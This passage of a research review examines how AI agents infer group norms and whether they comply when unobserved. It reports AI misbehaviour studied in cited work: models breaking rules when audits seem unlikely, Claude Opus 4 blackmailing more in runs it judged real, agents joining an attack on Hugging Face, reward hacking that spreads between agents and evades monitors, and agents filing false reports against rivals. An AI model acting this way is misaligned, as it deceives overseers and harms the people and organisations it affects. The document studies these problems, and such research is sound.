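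The models also tended to infer too many rules. When another model classified the statements in the newcomers' final guesses, it labelled 43% of Opus 5's as spurious, meaning that the true norm neither contained nor implied them. In one session, Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends left but also invented an exit route and some forbidden areas. The Bayesian newcomer in the orchard accumulated false norms too. Opus 5 still had the highest joint success, which is possible because a newcomer can often follow a nonexistent rule and still reach its goals. The score records only violations of the true norm, so it doesn't measure a model's unnecessary caution.

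Training on norms of this kind helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The most successful version practised choosing permitted actions and judging whether other agents' moves broke the norm. It became much better at those exercises, and its accuracy in judging moves under new norms rose from 53.4% to 83.6%. In the full test, however, its joint success rose only from 0 to 13.7% (7 of 51 tests), and its guesses still hardly changed after it saw others punished. A larger model might gain more, but learning to recognise violations in prepared examples did little to help this one discover norms while carrying out a task.

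### A debate with a hidden rule

Wynn and colleagues test the same ability in conversation. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, joins two members that run on GPT-5 nano to debate difficult multiple-choice questions. The newcomer answers more questions correctly when it can read the members' reasoning, but they share it only if the newcomer's message follows their norm. Some of the 48 norms require a symbol, a greeting or a certain number of paragraphs. Others require invented words, such as "drendal" in place of "and".

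A newcomer with only a record of its last ten debates rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues conclude that models need a *normative module*, a separate component that works out the norm and edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. But they never mentioned a norm in their instructions to the newcomer. They told it only to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others were unwilling to engage. In *LoSoNA*, telling Fable 5 in one sentence that a norm might apply nearly doubled its score. A similar sentence might have helped the newcomer that had only the record, so the result doesn't establish that a separate component is necessary.

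The researchers compared four modules:

- *Direct edit* shows a language model some past conversations and asks it to make the new message consistent with them. It never states a rule.
- *Infer and edit* first summarises the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit the summary.
- *Theory of mind* estimates what each member believes the norm to be and how strongly that member is enforcing it, then combines these estimates into a rule.
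- *Contrastive* compares messages that the members accepted with messages that they rejected, and looks for the difference.

Direct edit did best overall, producing messages that followed the norm about 61% of the time. Infer and edit depended heavily on the language model inside the module, and its messages followed the norm 6% of the time with Qwen3 8B, 12% with GPT-5 nano and 63% with the larger Gemma 4 31B. A wrong summary is harmful in this design because the module then edits every message to fit it.

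Some norms were also hard to carry out. The newcomers included a tick symbol 79% of the time, but used the word "true" exactly twice only 6% of the time. A module that fails on the second norm may have inferred it correctly and then miscounted. The prompt for the contrastive module's editor also requires plain text with no special characters, but a third of the 48 norms require a symbol or an emoji. This conflict may explain some of the norms the module never followed.

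### Modelling minds against inferring rules

Wynn and colleagues compared the theory-of-mind module with infer and edit on six norms, using Qwen3 8B for both. The theory-of-mind module, which modelled the members' beliefs, followed the norm 20.0% of the time, while infer and edit, which inferred a rule, followed it 2.1% of the time. Adding a question about what the members thought of the newcomer raised the first figure only to 21.1%.

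This result appears to strongly favour modelling minds over inferring rules, but it is hard to interpret. The average of 20% has a standard error of 14.8 points across the six norms. Scores of 94% on one norm and about 5% on each of the other five would produce those figures. The theory-of-mind module also called the language model five times after each debate, while the competing method called it once, so the module had more chances to correct mistakes.

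It also received better instructions, which were to compare the members' messages with the newcomer's and look for small words, symbols and punctuation that only the members used. This hint is very useful when the norm is to include a smiley. The infer-and-edit instructions were to summarise the members' "normative criteria", with no description of what such criteria might look like. In one session the module summarised them as clear, structured and precise reasoning that included the phrase "As an AI language model", although the norm was only to include the phrase.

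The theory-of-mind module had little chance to model separate minds, because the researchers pooled the members' messages without saying who had written which. It had to estimate each member's beliefs from the same unlabelled evidence. It also inferred a rule, since it began by stating the norm as a concrete instruction and ended by revising that instruction. The most plausible explanation for its advantage is that it made more attempts with a better hint. With Gemma 4 31B, the simpler module followed 63% of the norms without any model of the members' beliefs, although that average covers the full set of norms and so isn't directly comparable.

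The experiment also tests a narrower kind of mind-modelling than a robot would need to treat people as part of its environment. The module estimated what the members believed about the norm but didn't predict what they wanted or would do next. A fair test would give both modules the same number of calls and the same hints, label the speakers, and include members who disagree about the norm. If one member rejected a message that another accepted, a module that tracked individuals could learn something that a single shared rule would leave out.

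### Copying habits along with the norm

In another experiment, the members had personal habits as well as a shared norm. For example, everyone might have to include a lightning bolt, while one member also likes to use stars. Nobody objects when the stars are missing, so a newcomer that copies them is *over-imitating*. Psychologists use this term for children who copy pointless actions.

The modules that were best at following the norm also copied the most habits. In one case, the theory-of-mind module correctly identified the lightning bolt, but also treated a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every message. The evidence could have ruled out these extra requirements, since only a norm has to appear in every accepted message.

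Wynn and colleagues then limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that copied these habits could run out of words before it answered the question. Norm-following and accuracy both fell steeply with nearly every module, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, which had done best before.

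The researchers contrast this with children, who also over-imitate, but selectively. Children tend to copy a pointless action because they take it to be a norm, and an earlier study found that preschoolers copied less when copying left them materially worse off. The modules copied just as readily when it ruined their answers. This is unsurprising for direct edit, because it was told to make each message consistent with the patterns in past conversations, and a sonnet at the start of every message is such a pattern. The copying is better evidence of poor norm inference in the contrastive module, which was told to find the simplest rule that separates accepted messages from rejected ones.

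*NormGym* reports a more encouraging result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as leaving by the same door. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, both of which forbade a particular door. In one of them, the model inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the agents' habit of pausing after every step.

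The model handled these norms easily, so the test was not demanding. But GPT-5.6 Sol is also far more capable than the models in the debate modules, and it had direct evidence that ignoring the habit went unpunished. Wynn and colleagues argue that poor prompts and insufficient scale don't fully explain the gap they found. Their experiments can't rule out either explanation, since the largest model they tested in the modules was Gemma 4 31B and the prompts sometimes encouraged copying.

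The two papers appeared in October and November 2026, but newer, stronger models than the ones they tested are already available. Park and colleagues' simulations used a newer Claude Opus than *NormGym* did. No one appears to have published results for the newest models on either test. Their scores may well be higher, particularly in *NormGym*, where Opus 5 already complied in more than half of the tests. But a higher score alone wouldn't show whether they had begun to learn from other agents' penalties as well as their own.

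## Whether an agent complies when no penalty is expected

A newcomer that has correctly inferred a group's norm still has to choose whether to follow it when nobody is likely to react. In the care home, the robot gains 6 points by crossing in front of the television instead of going round. Suppose a viewer who notices it crossing calls a nurse, who makes it wait, and it loses 12 points by waiting. Two robots know the television rule and judge whether anyone will notice equally well. One subtracts only the expected loss from the wait. The other also subtracts 10 points for breaking the rule whenever it crosses. The table gives the value of crossing compared with going round.

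| Chance that someone notices | Robot that counts only the sanction | Robot with a violation cost as well |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −6 | −16 |
| 75% | −3 | −13 |
| 50% | 0 | −10 |
| 25% | +3 | −7 |
| 0% | +6 | −4 |

While the chance is above 50%, both robots go round, so an observer could not tell them apart. As the viewers fall asleep and the chance drops below 50%, the robot that considers only the sanction starts to cross, while the other keeps going round even when everyone is asleep.

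The violation cost applies whether or not anybody sees the robot cross, but a large enough gain can still outweigh it. If the designers raise the reward for prompt delivery so that crossing gains 15 points, the second robot also crosses whenever the chance of being noticed is below about 42%. A higher violation cost would stop it again, until the gain grew large enough to outweigh that too. To rule out crossing at any gain, the designers would have to remove it from the robot's options.

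Legal philosophers have discussed a similar contrast. In an 1897 lecture, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes said that anyone who wants to know only the law should look at it as a "bad man" does, who cares only about what the courts will do to him. H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this leaves out people who take an *internal point of view*, who accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct and for criticising others. Someone who only predicts behaviour sees a red light as a sign that cars will probably stop, while a driver who accepts the rule sees it as a reason to stop. The robot that counts only the sanction acts like Holmes's bad man. The other robot is closer to Hart's driver, although subtracting 10 points is only a small part of what Hart meant by accepting a rule.

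Language models vary in whether they comply when a penalty is unlikely. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified supplier charged $2,800. When the prompt simply stated the requirement, ten of the models complied every time. When it added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell to 34%, and it returned to 100% when a larger fine was likely. Five models stayed at 100% throughout this comparison. Okamoto and colleagues liken the drop to a study of daycare centres, where a fine for late pick-ups made parents come late more often because they treated it as a fee. The models may also have assumed stricter enforcement when the prompt didn't mention any. When an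 urgent deadline increased the gain from breaking the rule, with the rule worded neutrally and the same small fine, even the steadier models mostly broke it, and every model's compliance was 9% or lower.

### The argument that training rewards not getting caught

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that current alignment training cannot be expected to produce agents that follow norms regardless of what they could gain by breaking them and whether anyone is watching. By alignment training they mean training that rewards or penalises a model's behaviour. Their main example is an email agent that negotiates a deal and must not disclose the private content of the messages it handles.

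They first argue that a reward cannot exclude a reason from consideration. A person who accepts a duty of confidentiality doesn't count closing a deal as a reason to disclose a message, although she might disclose one to protect someone from violence. A reward can only subtract points for disclosure, so the agent is still free to disclose when the deal is worth more than the points it loses.

Training subtracts those points only when a reviewer or an automatic scorer notices the disclosure. An agent that never discloses and one that discloses only when nobody would notice both lose no points for disclosure, so the penalties do not favor never disclosing.

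Rewarding an agent for finishing tasks can favour one that complies only when it expects a penalty. Baum and colleagues use the term *goal pressure* for how strongly training rewards success compared with stopping or handing the decision back. Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 training episodes, the agent can close a deal only through a prohibited disclosure that the scorer would miss, and that each deal earns 10 points. An agent that discloses in those episodes finishes 200 points ahead of one that never does. If an honest report that no deal is possible earned 8 points, the lead would shrink to 40. At 10 points the lead would vanish, but the agent would then have little reason to persist with deals it could close honestly.

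They argue that no behavioural test can show that a model complies unconditionally, because the test would have to record what the model does when nothing is recording it. They conclude that designers must make it impossible to violate norms that no gain should outweigh, instead of relying on the model to comply.

### Whether reward can teach more than a price

The claim about what a reward can express doesn't settle what a trained agent will be like. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and habits that led to it, and need not become something the agent cares about. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may learn to recognise rubbish and pick it up without thinking about reward. By the same reasoning, an email agent might learn not to consider disclosure, just as many people keep confidences without working out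 what they would gain by breaking them.

Baum and colleagues accept that something like a constraint might emerge inside a trained network, but reply that nothing in the training objective selects for it. This position is weaker and more plausible than their premise that reward can instil a norm *only* as a penalty to be weighed against benefits. An agent that never considers disclosure would receive the same reward in training as one that considers it but is always deterred by the penalty, so the reward could produce either.

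In the essay, Turner mostly discusses agents that learn from scratch, and notes that he had not analysed how training a model on text first changes the starting point. A language model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders when reinforcement learning begins. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other implied the reverse. They then gave the copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise.

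A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would earn reward, and this dependence had grown during training. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce the kind of agent Baum and colleagues describe, though it doesn't show what happens when developers add safety training.

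Developers also train models in ways that involve no reward. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic reduced harmful actions in staged dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations lowered the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas, worked as well as the largest set of staged temptations. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues found that such gains lasted through later reinforcement learning.

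Baum and colleagues concede that training on documents and examples attaches no penalty to a violation, so their argument about penalties doesn't apply to it. They add that such training provides no more evidence than training with rewards does about how a model behaves when unobserved. That is true, but it changes the objection from one about what training can teach to one about what developers can verify.

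### How strongly training favours conditional compliance

In their earlier paper, *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) took no side on whether training ends in unconditional or conditional compliance. Training might favour an agent that never checks whether anyone is watching, because such an agent is simpler. But language models can already recognise when they are being tested, and training may make use of that ability. The newer argument adds goal pressure as a reason to expect conditional compliance.

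This selection depends on the agent judging correctly when a disclosure would go unnoticed. Suppose the email agent earns 10 points for the deal and loses 100 if somebody notices the disclosure. If somebody notices one disclosure in ten, the other nine earn 90 points in total and the noticed one loses a net 90, so the agent breaks even. At any higher rate, training favours an agent that never discloses. Random audits can therefore reverse the selection, at least while agents are poor at predicting them. Baum and colleagues object that the agent would still be responding to an expected penalty, which a big enough deal could outweigh. They also expect agents to get better at telling when somebody would notice.

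The selection also requires tasks that an agent can complete only by breaking a rule, and such tasks do occur. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills in which an estimated 30–40% of the targets could not be exploited as intended. About 700 agents joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. According to Baum and colleagues, the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. Many worried about a check of their records that had apparently never existed, so they were responding to what they believed about detection, whether or not it was true. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports a small-scale version of the selection. When training penalised the cheating that a monitor flagged, almost all the cheating that remained was of the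 kind the monitor missed, but another training method avoided this.

Baum and colleagues claim to have established only the direction of the effect. Its size depends on two things developers control: how often training includes tasks with no honest solution, and whether an agent can earn credit for saying that a task has none.

### What a test can and cannot establish

Tests can at least expose conditional compliance. In an experiment that Baum and colleagues cite, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first judge whether it was in a test. It then blackmailed someone in 55.1% of the runs it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged to be tests. Højmark and colleagues go further by changing what a model believes about rewards and then checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

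A model that passes a test is harder to judge. Baum and colleagues say that its good behaviour gives no estimate of what it would do unobserved, since it may have recognised the test. This seems too strong while models recognise tests imperfectly. In a study they cite, the best model could tell which of two transcripts was a test and which was real use about 83% of the time. If an agent that complies only when watched mistook a test for real use one time in five, and broke the rule whenever it did, it would pass 50 independent tests only about once in 70,000 attempts. A clean record on those tests would therefore be strong evidence that a model is not such an agent.

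The 50 tests need to be independent. If they all share a feature that the agent recognises, it will pass them all, and the record will provide little more evidence than a single result. The evidence also weakens as models get better at recognising tests. Behavioural tests can therefore provide some evidence that an agent complies unconditionally, but developers can't measure how much without knowing how well the model recognises their tests.

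### Agents designed to want to comply

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan justified leaving sanctions out of their simulations partly on the grounds that motivation is less of a problem for machines than for people, since designers can often give machines a motive to comply. This is true in their orchard because they wrote the violation cost into the agents' objective. The agents do not have to acquire this motive through training, so the argument about detection does not apply.

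A language model has no such line of code. Its designers can write "do not disclose private messages" in its instructions, but training determines how the model responds to them. The remark therefore holds for planners with an explicit objective but is circular when applied to models that learn their motives. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that sanctions matter where designers can't control agents' motives.

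Baum and colleagues propose enforcing the most important norms outside the model, in the software that carries out its actions. The email agent could handle ordinary correspondence freely, but a message to anyone outside an approved list would need a person's consent. Without that consent, the software would block the message, no matter how valuable the deal was or whether the agent believed it was being watched. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this would work less well against disclosures hidden by paraphrase in a permitted message.

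This solution requires designers to know the norm in advance, whereas an agent needs norm inference for the rules that nobody wrote down. A care home can lock its robot out of the medicine cabinet, but it can't lock it out of the space in front of the television only while someone is watching. Many such rules may not need to be enforced this strictly. Baum and colleagues agree that people mean some norms to be weighed against other considerations, and that a penalty is enough for those. They leave norms that need interpretation to the model's own dispositions, under human oversight. Neither remedy gives much assurance that an agent will follow an inferred norm that no gain should outweigh, such as an unwritten expectation about a resident's privacy.

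### Agents that enforce norms on each other

Whether an agent complies only when it expects a penalty would matter less if more violations were detected, and in a large population the other agents are well placed to detect them. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied language-model agents that could report each other while competing in three simulated settings: marketing products on social media, answering users' requests as rival chatbots, and fishing in a shared lake. Each setting had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. A reported agent could be removed, after which it earned nothing.

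Half the agents were meant to be good and half bad. The researchers made the bad agents in four ways. One was to train a model on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code. The other three used prompts, ranging from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to abuse the reporting system.

The simplest mechanism removed every agent that anyone reported. Bad agents filed false reports against their competitors, even when their training and prompts had not mentioned this tactic. With the specially trained bad agents, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot settings. In the fishing setting, these bad agents mostly filed accurate reports, probably because overfishing by others reduced their own catch. They enforced the norm or misused the reporting mechanism depending on which benefited them, just as the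 self-driving car merged wherever it predicted that another driver would brake.

Having a small language model check each report helped in eleven of the twelve combinations of setting and bad agent, and made no difference in the other. But false reporters lost nothing when the check rejected their reports. Removing those reporters too deterred abuse, though it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake.

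The sturdier mechanism has two ingredients, a reliability score for each reporter and penalties that grow with each false report. The score is

r = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k · (1 + 2 + … + f))

where v is the number of reports that passed the check, f is the number that failed, and k sets how harshly failures count. Every agent starts at 2/3. With k at 3, one false report lowers a new agent's score to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6. An agent with ten valid reports and one false one still has 0.75. The platform checks an accused agent only when the scores of those who reported it add up to at least 2/3, so it soon stops acting on an unreliable reporter's word alone.

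The table gives the lowest and highest results for each mechanism across the twelve combinations. A result of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better.

| Mechanism | What the platform does | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes every reported agent | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | Checks each report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | Also removes reporters whose reports fail | 0.72 | 6.83 |
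| RepVote | Weighs reports by the reporter's reliability | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | Also increases the penalty for each false report | 1.77 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote never had the highest peak, but it came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations, which makes it the safest choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect. The results measure which agents the platform removed, not whether the threat of removal made any agent comply. An agent that broke norms only where no rival could see would escape all five mechanisms.

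False reports can also mislead agents that infer norms from punishment. Under the naive mechanism, a newcomer who assumed that every removed agent had broken a norm would learn from many false accusations. A mechanism that protects good agents therefore also makes sanctions better evidence of the norms.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Violations that nobody punishes can also mislead a newcomer. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade cheating to pass the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. An automatic check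 labelled the work "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if not.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of agents cheated if they saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even with an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated when a sentence explained that passing code would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

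Many agents cheated even after seeing other agents' cheats rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated as well. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater lowered copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests two explanations. An accepted cheat may look like permission, which would explain why the label made such a difference. Any cheat, accepted or rejected, also shows agents a method that works. An agent that has learned how to pass from a rejected example may reasonably doubt that its own attempt will be caught, so the result doesn't show that the agent thought cheating was allowed.

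The effect varied by model and problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one already accepted in the record.

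### Unpunished violations as evidence about norms

Vaid interprets the accepted label as a signal of what the group tolerates, which is the kind of signal an agent built to infer norms looks for. Seeing others break a stated rule without consequences is often good evidence that nobody enforces it, and the agents in *Normative Modules* needed such evidence to learn which institution to ignore. In Vaid's experiments, the same inference would be a mistake. The automatic check accepted any code that passed the tests and missed the cheating, so its acceptance was not evidence that anyone approved.

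An unpunished violation is evidence against a norm only if someone could have noticed it. Suppose the care robot is 90% sure of the television rule when it sees a cleaner walk in front of the set, and nobody reacts. The robot's confidence should fall to about 31% if the viewers are awake and would object to 95% of violations, but stay at 90% if they are asleep.

An error here can undo the benefit of a violation cost. If the robot weights its violation cost by its confidence in the norm, as the agents in the orchard did, a cost of 10 counts as 9 points at 90% confidence, and the robot forgoes the 6 points it would gain by crossing. If it doesn't notice that the viewers were asleep and so lowers its confidence to 31%, the cost counts as only 3.1 points and it crosses. The violation cost applies whether or not anyone sees the robot, but the robot can still learn to break a rule by watching others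 who weren't caught.

Designers could prevent this for explicit rules by not letting the agent lower its confidence in a rule because of what other agents do. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule, and most of them would have done better to hold on to it. An agent can infer an unwritten rule only from behaviour and reactions, so it has to estimate who could have seen each violation before it treats their silence as consent.

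## Norms that are harmful, disputed or out of date

If an agent follows a group's norms even when nobody is watching, its behaviour can be no better than those norms. People may uphold a rule that most of them privately dislike, disagree about which rule applies, or keep following a rule after the reason for it has gone. An agent that infers norms accurately will learn these rules too.

### What husbands in Riyadh thought of each other

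In Saudi Arabia, husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. In a national survey of young married men in early 2018, only 4% said that their wife worked outside the home. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that most of the other husbands did not disapprove of wives working outside the home, although an observer might infer that they did from how few wives worked.

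Researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same area, and on average each man knew 15 of the others. Each man answered anonymously on his phone whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. He then guessed how many of the others in his session agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. 87% of the men agreed, but about three quarters underestimated how many others did.

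Half the men, chosen at random, then saw how the men in their session had answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. About 32% of the men who had seen the answers chose the service, compared with 23% of those who had not. The increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support. Among them, about 33% of those who had seen the answers chose the service, compared with 21% of those who had not. The information made no difference to the rest.

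Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men again. Among the men who had not seen the answers, 6% said their wife had since applied for a job outside the home and 1% said she had interviewed for one. Among those who had seen them, the figures were 16% and 6%. These are the husbands' own reports, and the sample was too small to show whether more wives had found work.

The researchers also worked with a company that was hiring women to conduct survey interviews for a day, either by phone from home or face to face in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Some applicants first learned that 82% of men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to about 33%.

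Bursztyn and colleagues call this *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most people hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) summarises similar findings about student drinking, climate policy and other subjects. Such norms can last a long time and then collapse quickly once people learn what others think.

But one question does not capture everything people believe about a subject. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students in Riyadh, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working, but found markedly different patterns in answers about how their work affects the family.

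### What an agent would have learned

Suppose a software agent had helped families in Riyadh run their households and had learned the local norms by watching them. It would have seen hardly any wives working outside the home, and each new household would have made it more confident of a rule against this. The agent would have been mistaken, because the households share a false belief about their neighbours, not a rule. An observer who sees people walking round a wet lawn and infers a rule against stepping on the grass makes the same kind of mistake.

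The study did not measure how men treat a neighbour whose wife works, so we don't know whether anybody enforced a rule against it. Perhaps nobody would have objected, and the norm existed only in people's expectations. Or perhaps men who privately approved would have criticised the neighbour anyway, to protect their own reputations. In that case the agent would be wrong to conclude that people want the rule, even though they do enforce it.

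Asking people would help only if the agent asked the right question. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests that one way to identify a group's norms is to ask members whether something is allowed. In Riyadh, each man might well have answered that question with his mistaken guess about the others. The agent would have needed to ask him in private what he himself thought.

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) concerns how much support people think there is, which can differ from how much there is. An agent built on a language model could confuse the two and repeat the public's error.

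An agent can also make a mistaken norm stronger. Suppose 17 of 20 residents in the care home would not mind if somebody walked in front of the television, but each thinks most of the others would. Everybody walks around it, so the robot infers a rule against crossing. If its designers built it to enforce rules as well as follow them, it scolds the next visitor who crosses. The residents then see an objection that they had previously only imagined.

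Ignoring the norm would not be safe either. Three of the 20 residents do mind, and a wife in Riyadh might face criticism even if most men privately supported her. The experiments suggest the milder option of telling people what others think and letting them decide. This requires an honest, anonymous poll, because an agent that announced a false figure could persuade a group to abandon a norm that most members want.

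### Standards for each role

Several recent proposals would still have AI systems follow norms, but not simply whichever norms they find in force. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that each system should follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people affected. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would, for instance by respecting the user's values, admitting when two options are hard to compare and refusing to harm others directly.

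The paper accepts that many social norms are oppressive and can shape people's preferences against their own interests. This is a problem for polls as well as for observation, because someone who has adapted to a bad rule may sincerely say she approves of it. Negotiation at least lets the people under the rule argue against it. At the hotel in Riyadh, the researchers asked husbands about other husbands, whereas a negotiated standard would also have to satisfy their wives.

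A vote in which everybody counts equally may not be enough. If most people who label training data miss a form of discrimination, a system trained on their majority judgment will miss it too. *Beyond Preferences* suggests giving more weight to the people the harm would affect most, and in some cases a veto, for example to copyright holders whose work a model might copy. To decide who deserves the extra weight, designers need to know how much each group stands to lose.

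The paper also argues that complying with a limited set of norms takes less computation than inferring everyone's preferences. This is plausible for a system that is given its standards, but the people who negotiate those standards do part of the work instead, because they have to determine whose interests the standards affect. When the parties cannot agree, or nobody has time to ask them, the paper proposes using norms that they *would* agree to, and the machine may then have to determine those interests itself.

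### Agreements that nobody has made

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, describe how a machine might apply *contractualism*, the view that people with different values can decide what to do by working out what they would agree to under fair conditions. Ideally, everyone affected would meet and bargain, but a robot cannot arrange that for every routine task, such as carrying tea. Levine and colleagues therefore want it to choose among substitutes that take less time and effort.

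A system can estimate what people would agree to in several ways. Following an existing rule, treated as the stored result of an earlier bargain, takes the least computation. *Virtual bargaining* takes more, because the system models each person's interests and simulates the negotiation. In *universalization*, the system predicts what would happen if everybody acted in the same way. On this view, a rule is out of date when people would no longer agree to it, and the system can discover this by simulating a new bargain.

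Levine and colleagues offer one way to score an arrangement x:

Mutual benefit = Δu_1(x) · Δu_2(x) · … · Δu_N(x)

Here Δu_i(x) is how much person i gains compared with having no agreement, and N is the number of people affected. Suppose the robot is forbidden to cross in front of the television, and the rule stays unless two residents, Ann and Bob, agree to change it. Ann usually waits for her tea at the window, while Bob watches television all day. If the robot could cross only in emergencies, each would gain 4 points. If it could cross at any time, Ann would gain 9 and Bob 1. The product of their gains is 16 for the emergency exception and 9 for free crossing, so the formula selects the exception, even though free crossing has the higher total, 10 against 8. Multiplying the gains favours arrangements that share the benefit more evenly.

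The system also subtracts points for the computation it uses to reach a decision. Suppose it subtracts 3 points for simulating the bargain, and the robot estimates an even chance that the simulation will lead it to the emergency exception. The expected benefit is 8 − 3 = 5 points, compared with 0 for keeping the old rule, so the simulation is worthwhile. It probably would not be worthwhile for an ordinary cup of tea, and the robot would go round.

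Subtracting points for computation from the product of people's gains works badly as the number of people changes. If ten residents each gain 4 points, the product is over a million, and if each gains half a point, it is about 0.001. A 3-point deduction for computation would be trivial in the first case and prohibitive in the second. Designers could fix this by taking the tenth root of the product, which brings the figures back to 4 and 0.5.

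A more serious problem is that people agree to rules from unequal bargaining positions. A resident who can't afford any other care home gains from almost any terms this one offers, so a simulated version of him would accept rules that a richer resident would refuse. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that rest on deception, manipulation or coercion, but a resident may have few alternatives even if nobody has coerced him. *Beyond Preferences* discusses stricter conditions, such as a fair starting position or terms that nobody could reasonably reject, but doesn't settle on one.

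Virtual bargaining can therefore reject a bad norm, but only by estimating what each person gains or loses. Inferring norms was supposed to spare the agent much of this work. Levine and colleagues do allow the agent to fill in unknown or unimportant details with reasonable assumptions about people in general. Such assumptions may be good enough for tea, but they would have been risky in Riyadh, where the usual assumption about what other men thought was wrong.

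### Institutions that can change a rule

In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) rely more on human institutions. They use the term *classification institution* for whatever establishes which behaviour a group's members should punish, such as a court, a legislature or informal discussion in a small community.

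People need rules that are stable enough to plan around, but they also need to be able to change them. Hadfield and colleagues argue that courts and legislatures make both possible. A legislature can require seat belts from a certain date, and after some adjustment people start to expect others to wear them. In the care home, a residents' meeting could drop the television rule, and everyone would know the next day. If the residents voted by secret ballot, they would also learn that most of them had never wanted the rule.

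An agent that follows such an institution can keep up with its decisions without its own theory of which norms are good, and Hadfield does not want researchers to supply one. When she repeated her ICML talk in August 2025, she agreed that there are terrible values and terrible communities, but called this "the human problem". She said that if researchers chose the good values to put into machines, the result would be undemocratic and unstable. She also distinguished aligning AI with institutions from letting AI take part in them, and left open whether agents should ever help to change norms. The talk's ICML abstract proposes jury procedures through which people would oversee what models do.

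This division of labour is attractive, but an agent cannot easily stay out of the process. Under the essay's proposal, agents would help enforce norms, but Wynn and colleagues note that enforcement can stabilise almost any rule, however arbitrary. Hadfield herself raised the hard case of whether AI agents should boycott a company that discriminates by race in its hiring. An agent offered a contract with the company would be involved either way, because signing helps the company carry on and refusing is a sanction.

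The theory explains how groups maintain rules, so it applies to cruel rules as well as good ones. Hadfield and colleagues add a standard by describing a *democratic* order, in which the institution reflects the equal worth of all members, listens to them and is ultimately under their control. Members can then express their individual interests through votes, hearings and complaints, so the agent need not model all of those interests itself.

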